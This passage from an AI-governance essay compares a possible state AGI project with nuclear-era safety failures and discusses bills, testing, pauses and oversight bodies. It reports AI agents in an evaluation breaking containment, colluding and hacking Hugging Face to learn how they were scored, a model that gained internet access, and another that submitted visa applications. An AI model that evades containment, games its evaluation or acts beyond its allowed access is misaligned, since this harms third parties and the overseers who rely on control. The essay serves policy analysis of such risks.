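| Main requirement | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

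All three would leave stronger state laws in place. The first version of FRONTIER, from July, had Republican sponsors and would have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules (Ripon Advance 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*).

Sponsors must reintroduce any of these bills that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). SAFE AI would let the government order emergency halts almost at once, but most of its other measures would start 18 months after it became law. Even if it passed in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028.

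### Testing time

Testing a model before release is the closest equivalent to cooling fuel at Hanford, because both reduce the danger and take time. The iodine in the fuel decayed on its own, but delaying a release makes the model safer only if testers find the problems and developers fix them.

A test that holds up only the public release sets a developer back fairly little. The developer can keep building the next model during the test, so each model comes out 30 days late but the delays do not add up. Hanford's plutonium would likewise have arrived 50 days later without any fall in output.

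The delays can add up if the test also delays use inside the company, as SAFE AI would require. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents already do a crucial part of the engineering of new AI systems, so a late model can make its successor late too. Over four generations of models, tests of 30 days each could delay the last by 120 days. A project that believed its rival was six months behind would lose a sixth of its lead by testing before release, and two-thirds by testing before internal use.

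Schedule pressure would therefore affect the internal tests most. These tests also guard against some of the worst accidents because, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, someone could steal a model, or it could escape human control, before its developer released it.

### Problems left for later

Hanford and Mayak put off dealing with their waste. An AI developer can likewise put off a safety question that seems unlikely to matter until models are stronger. Hastings-Woodhouse found in 2025 that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had not yet specified which capabilities would trigger its next level of precautions, although it expected to reach that level within two years. xAI had named the tests it would use to track dangerous capabilities but not the scores at which it would act.

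The largest such question is whether people can control AI that is more intelligent than they are. Some proposals would leave much of this research until shortly before such systems arrive, when scientists would know more about them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 works, describes the philosopher Toby Ord's argument against this. Soviet spies got into Los Alamos despite its security, so Ord expects that an AI project's main ideas would leak too. Its rivals would then be close behind, leaving little time for safety research at the end.

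The comparison with nuclear waste understates the difficulty. Mayak's designers knew that the tanks needed cooling and how to provide it, but nobody yet knows how to control much more intelligent AI, or whether a few years of research would be enough to find out.

### The July incident and OpenAI's pauses

Fallout from the Castle Bravo test crossed the boundaries its planners had drawn. In July 2026, a test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also crossed its boundaries. While the company was evaluating the cybersecurity skills of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

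METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August 2026. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

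Bravo's designers understood much of the physics and still predicted less than half of the actual yield. There is no comparable theory for predicting what a group of AI agents will do, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that new capabilities can surprise a model's developers. When nobody can calculate the worst outcome, safety depends on containment, and containment failed in July.

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in the following months. On 18 August, according to Axios, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that this training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop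 a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

These pauses are good evidence that a company in a race can stop. But both followed incidents, as did most safety improvements in the older programmes. OpenAI's managers also decided when to stop and when to resume, so the pauses don't show what would happen if a safety team wanted to stop and managers refused.

### Dates and unfinished controls

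None of the official American plans sets a date for reaching AGI. If a state project had a deadline, perhaps tied to an election or a rival's expected launch, the R-16 and Soyuz 1 disasters suggest that its managers would find it much easier to grant a day's delay than a month's.

The fixed dates so far are for safety measures. On 3 December the White House published deadlines for the six companies that had signed the accord (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

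| Area | What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Set up its own group to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside checks | Engage an auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
| Technical controls | Publish a schedule for introducing them | 31 December 2026 |
| Technical controls | Adopt minimum standards for them | 31 January 2027 |
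| Board | Try to have independent directors meet to check progress | 31 January 2027 |

A deadline can protect a safety step that would otherwise keep slipping, but it can also reward people for meeting it only on paper. The companies had 28 days to hire an auditor, but the audit itself has no deadline. Drug regulators rush decisions through in December, and the drugs they approve that month cause more harm than those approved at other times.

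The January deadline for minimum standards recalls K-19, which the Soviet navy accepted without working emergency cooling. The government is asking for common minimum standards after the products have gone into service, and some of the six companies' models already have hundreds of millions of users. The comparison is not exact, because some of the companies have had their own safety controls for years. Developers can also correct software after release much more easily than a shipyard can refit a reactor, although they cannot correct copies that someone has stolen or downloaded.

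### Secrecy and the three dismissals

Outsiders know a good deal about the July incident because METR was able to investigate it and publish its findings. A classified state project might not let such an organisation in, and its staff could face prosecution for describing what they saw.

Private companies also restrict information, and a dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell whether they are protecting secrets or suppressing criticism. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

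The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety, according to the Associated Press. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public accounts do not settle who is right. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, other employees may now be slower to talk to outside investigators. If the researchers' account is correct, the case resembles that of Thomas Baron, the Apollo inspector who lost his job after reporting faults that were mostly real. An independent body that could see the evidence would help in either case.

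### Would one project be more careful than several companies?

The safety argument for a central project is that American companies would stop racing one another. The project could also protect its models better than companies can. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. She suggests the government might be able to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts, to take over enough computing power to end private development of the most advanced AI, though lawyers disagree about this. She takes no position on whether the government should.

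A state project that ended competition at home would still face competition abroad. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, when all teams know each other's capabilities, reducing the number of teams from five to two cuts the chance of disaster from 67 to 42 per cent at an enmity of 0.5. If the two remaining teams were states with an enmity of 1, the chance would be 67 per cent again. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that a merger helps only if it does not make the remaining rivals more hostile.

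The historical record gives little reason to expect a monopoly to slow down by itself. The Manhattan Project had no domestic competitor but hurried anyway, even after its leaders learned that Germany was far behind. The US Navy is a better precedent, because it accepted much longer construction times while keeping its monopoly on submarines, though only after 129 people died on *Thresher*.

Rendall and colleagues think a race to AGI would be dangerous even for the country in the lead. A rival might overtake it, fear of a shift in power might start a war, or people might lose control of the technology. A project that announced its aim as "racing to and acquiring" AGI would make it harder to persuade China that there was no race. Hatz describes a similar problem with the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an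 attempt to lock in American dominance.

Agreements between companies are a third possibility. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared standards to keep people in control of AI. According to The Next Web, they proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. Such an agreement could slow the companies without a government monopoly, but a company that doubted its rivals would comply would still have reason to cheat.

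### Limits of the nuclear analogy

Critics of the nuclear analogy argue that it can lead governments to the wrong institutions. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, writes that no government can now monopolise AI because private companies hold most of the investment, staff and intellectual property. Gibbons stresses that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a powerful model that anyone can use and improve. She thinks the useful part of the analogy is its warning about giving great power to one person, since the head of an AI company can decide to release a model much as a president can decide to launch a weapon.

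| | Nuclear weapons in the 1940s | Advanced AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Every bomb needed scarce uranium or plutonium | Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them |
| Developers | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Uses | Mainly weapons at first | Most kinds of office, scientific and military work |
| Knowledge of the hazard | Established physics, and earlier injuries from X-rays and radium | Experts disagree about how serious the main risks are |
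| Visibility to rivals | Large factories, and debris from tests | Software, which is hard to detect, though data centres are visible |

AI models can be copied, which makes accidents harder to contain. After Slotin's accident, Los Alamos could lock the core away and later melt it down, but a developer cannot do that with a leaked model.

People at Hanford, at Tyuratam and on K-27 knew the right precautions and skipped them because they were in a hurry, whereas AI developers often do not know what the right precautions are. A rushed AI project may therefore skip fewer known steps, but it also has less time for the research that would discover others. That harm would be hard to document afterwards, because the project's logs would not show that an undiscovered precaution was missing.

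Hatz defends the analogy between nuclear technology and AI against the charge that the two are too different. She argues that most of the works she reviewed use nuclear history for warnings, for ideas about strategy and to show that governments once took radical proposals seriously, rather than copying nuclear policies directly. The lessons about managers and deadlines do not depend on physics, since metal mines and drug regulators follow some of the same patterns. Lessons about controlling materials transfer less well because, although governments can restrict advanced chips, running copies of a trained model takes far less computing power than training it did.

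### A safety office that can stop work

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject key decisions, such as training a new model or expanding an existing model's access. Technical staff could also start an emergency pause, and the project would need positive evidence that it was safe to continue before passing certain checkpoints.

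The record strongly supports giving this authority to someone who does not have to deliver the product. Hempelmann could remove a man from plutonium work, but he answered to Oppenheimer and could not close the laboratory. Gerchik could not enforce his rules for clearing the R-16 launch pad against a marshal. The US Navy's certification programme worked better because a submarine needed the certificate before it could dive without restrictions, although the Navy still let *Scorpion* sail without one.

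Letting any employee call a pause would help but would not be enough. The seven people who watched Slotin could have objected, and most knew enough to do so, but they had grown used to the procedure.

A safety office also needs something to measure. Hempelmann's staff could act on a urine test because the laboratory had agreed on the limit beforehand. AI has no equivalent measure of danger, so Hastings-Woodhouse suggests requiring reports at regular intervals, whenever a model shows a listed capability, and whenever effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in how efficiently developers use it) grows by a set factor.

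She notes that in 2025 OpenAI's rules required new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it grew fourfold and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. Over a 64-fold increase, OpenAI would test six times, Anthropic three times and Google DeepMind twice. She wants the threshold for reporting a capability set well below the threshold for stopping, to give the project a safety margin. The office would still have to choose its thresholds on weak evidence, as Chicago's doctors did with plutonium, and revise them as it learned more.

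### Investigators from outside

Insiders ran the first inquiries into the Windscale and Apollo 1 fires. Both inquiries criticised the organisations involved, but senators learned of the Phillips review from the press.

The accord's external auditors improve on purely internal checks, but each company will hire its own. Under SAFE AI, government evaluators would work inside the companies and would be more independent of the people they inspect. In a state project, however, the same evaluators would be inspecting their own government. Macmillan met this difficulty in 1957, when he refused to appoint an independent committee on the grounds that all the real experts worked for the Atomic Energy Authority. A state AI project would therefore need investigators who had security clearances and answered to Congress or the courts, and it would have to train or recruit them before an accident.

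Liability could also help. SAFE AI would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The courts held Hanford's contractors liable in a similar way, but decades too late to affect the plant's cooling times. The government also paid for the contractors' legal defence, and a state AI project's contractors would probably ask for the same.

### Reporting across secrecy barriers

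Information about an accident has to reach people who can act on it. After Castle Bravo, orders for more survey flights sat in a radio room for about 12 hours. In 1959 the United States set up CRITIC, a system that sends urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials ahead of other messages. In its first year, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one, according to a CIA study that Hastings-Woodhouse cites. She suggests a similar channel for dangerous AI capabilities.

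The Super Intelligence Force has begun something similar. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and similar problems. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Stan reports that the task force's leaders warned the companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or a failure to take responsibility.

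Threats may speed up reports of incidents that a company cannot hide, but they could make smaller mistakes harder to discover. For the same reason, McLaughlin and colleagues advised processing plants not to punish staff who reported errors. Hastings-Woodhouse would let employees raise concerns through a representative, who would keep their names secret, and would require the project to resolve each concern instead of just recording it.

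Warnings also need to reach other developers doing similar work. Oak Ridge staff could handle uranium safely only after Feynman had explained why it was dangerous. A classified project could tell private companies what caused an accident without revealing how its model worked, much as American scientists warned the British about energy stored in graphite.

Sharing safety information with a rival state would be harder. Hatz describes a study of American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which found that sharing complex safety technologies required a lot of trust because explaining them could expose secrets. Describing an accident, such as a fire in pure oxygen, usually reveals less than sharing the design of a safety device.

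### Checking what a rival is doing

The Manhattan Project's leaders learned more than two years late that Germany had given up on a full-scale bomb effort, and they continued the project anyway. The unit that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for tracking rivals would address the delay in intelligence, but not the failure to act on it.

AI will be harder to track than bombs or missiles because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, analysts cannot count AI systems like aircraft, and measurements of what the systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. The House report shows how the same facts can support different policies. It argues that China's models are near the frontier, and that much of this apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, China may depend on American progress, so an American sprint would partly speed up China too. Better security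 would then protect the lead with fewer resources than working faster.

The chairs who wrote the report want the United States to build more AI, which gives them a reason to conclude that there is a race. An agency whose budget depends on a race has a similar reason. The people who assess the rival should therefore not work for the project's managers. The project's leaders could also write down in advance what evidence would make them slow down, such as a finding that the rival was more than a year behind. The Manhattan Project had no such rule, so nothing obliged its leaders to reconsider the pace.
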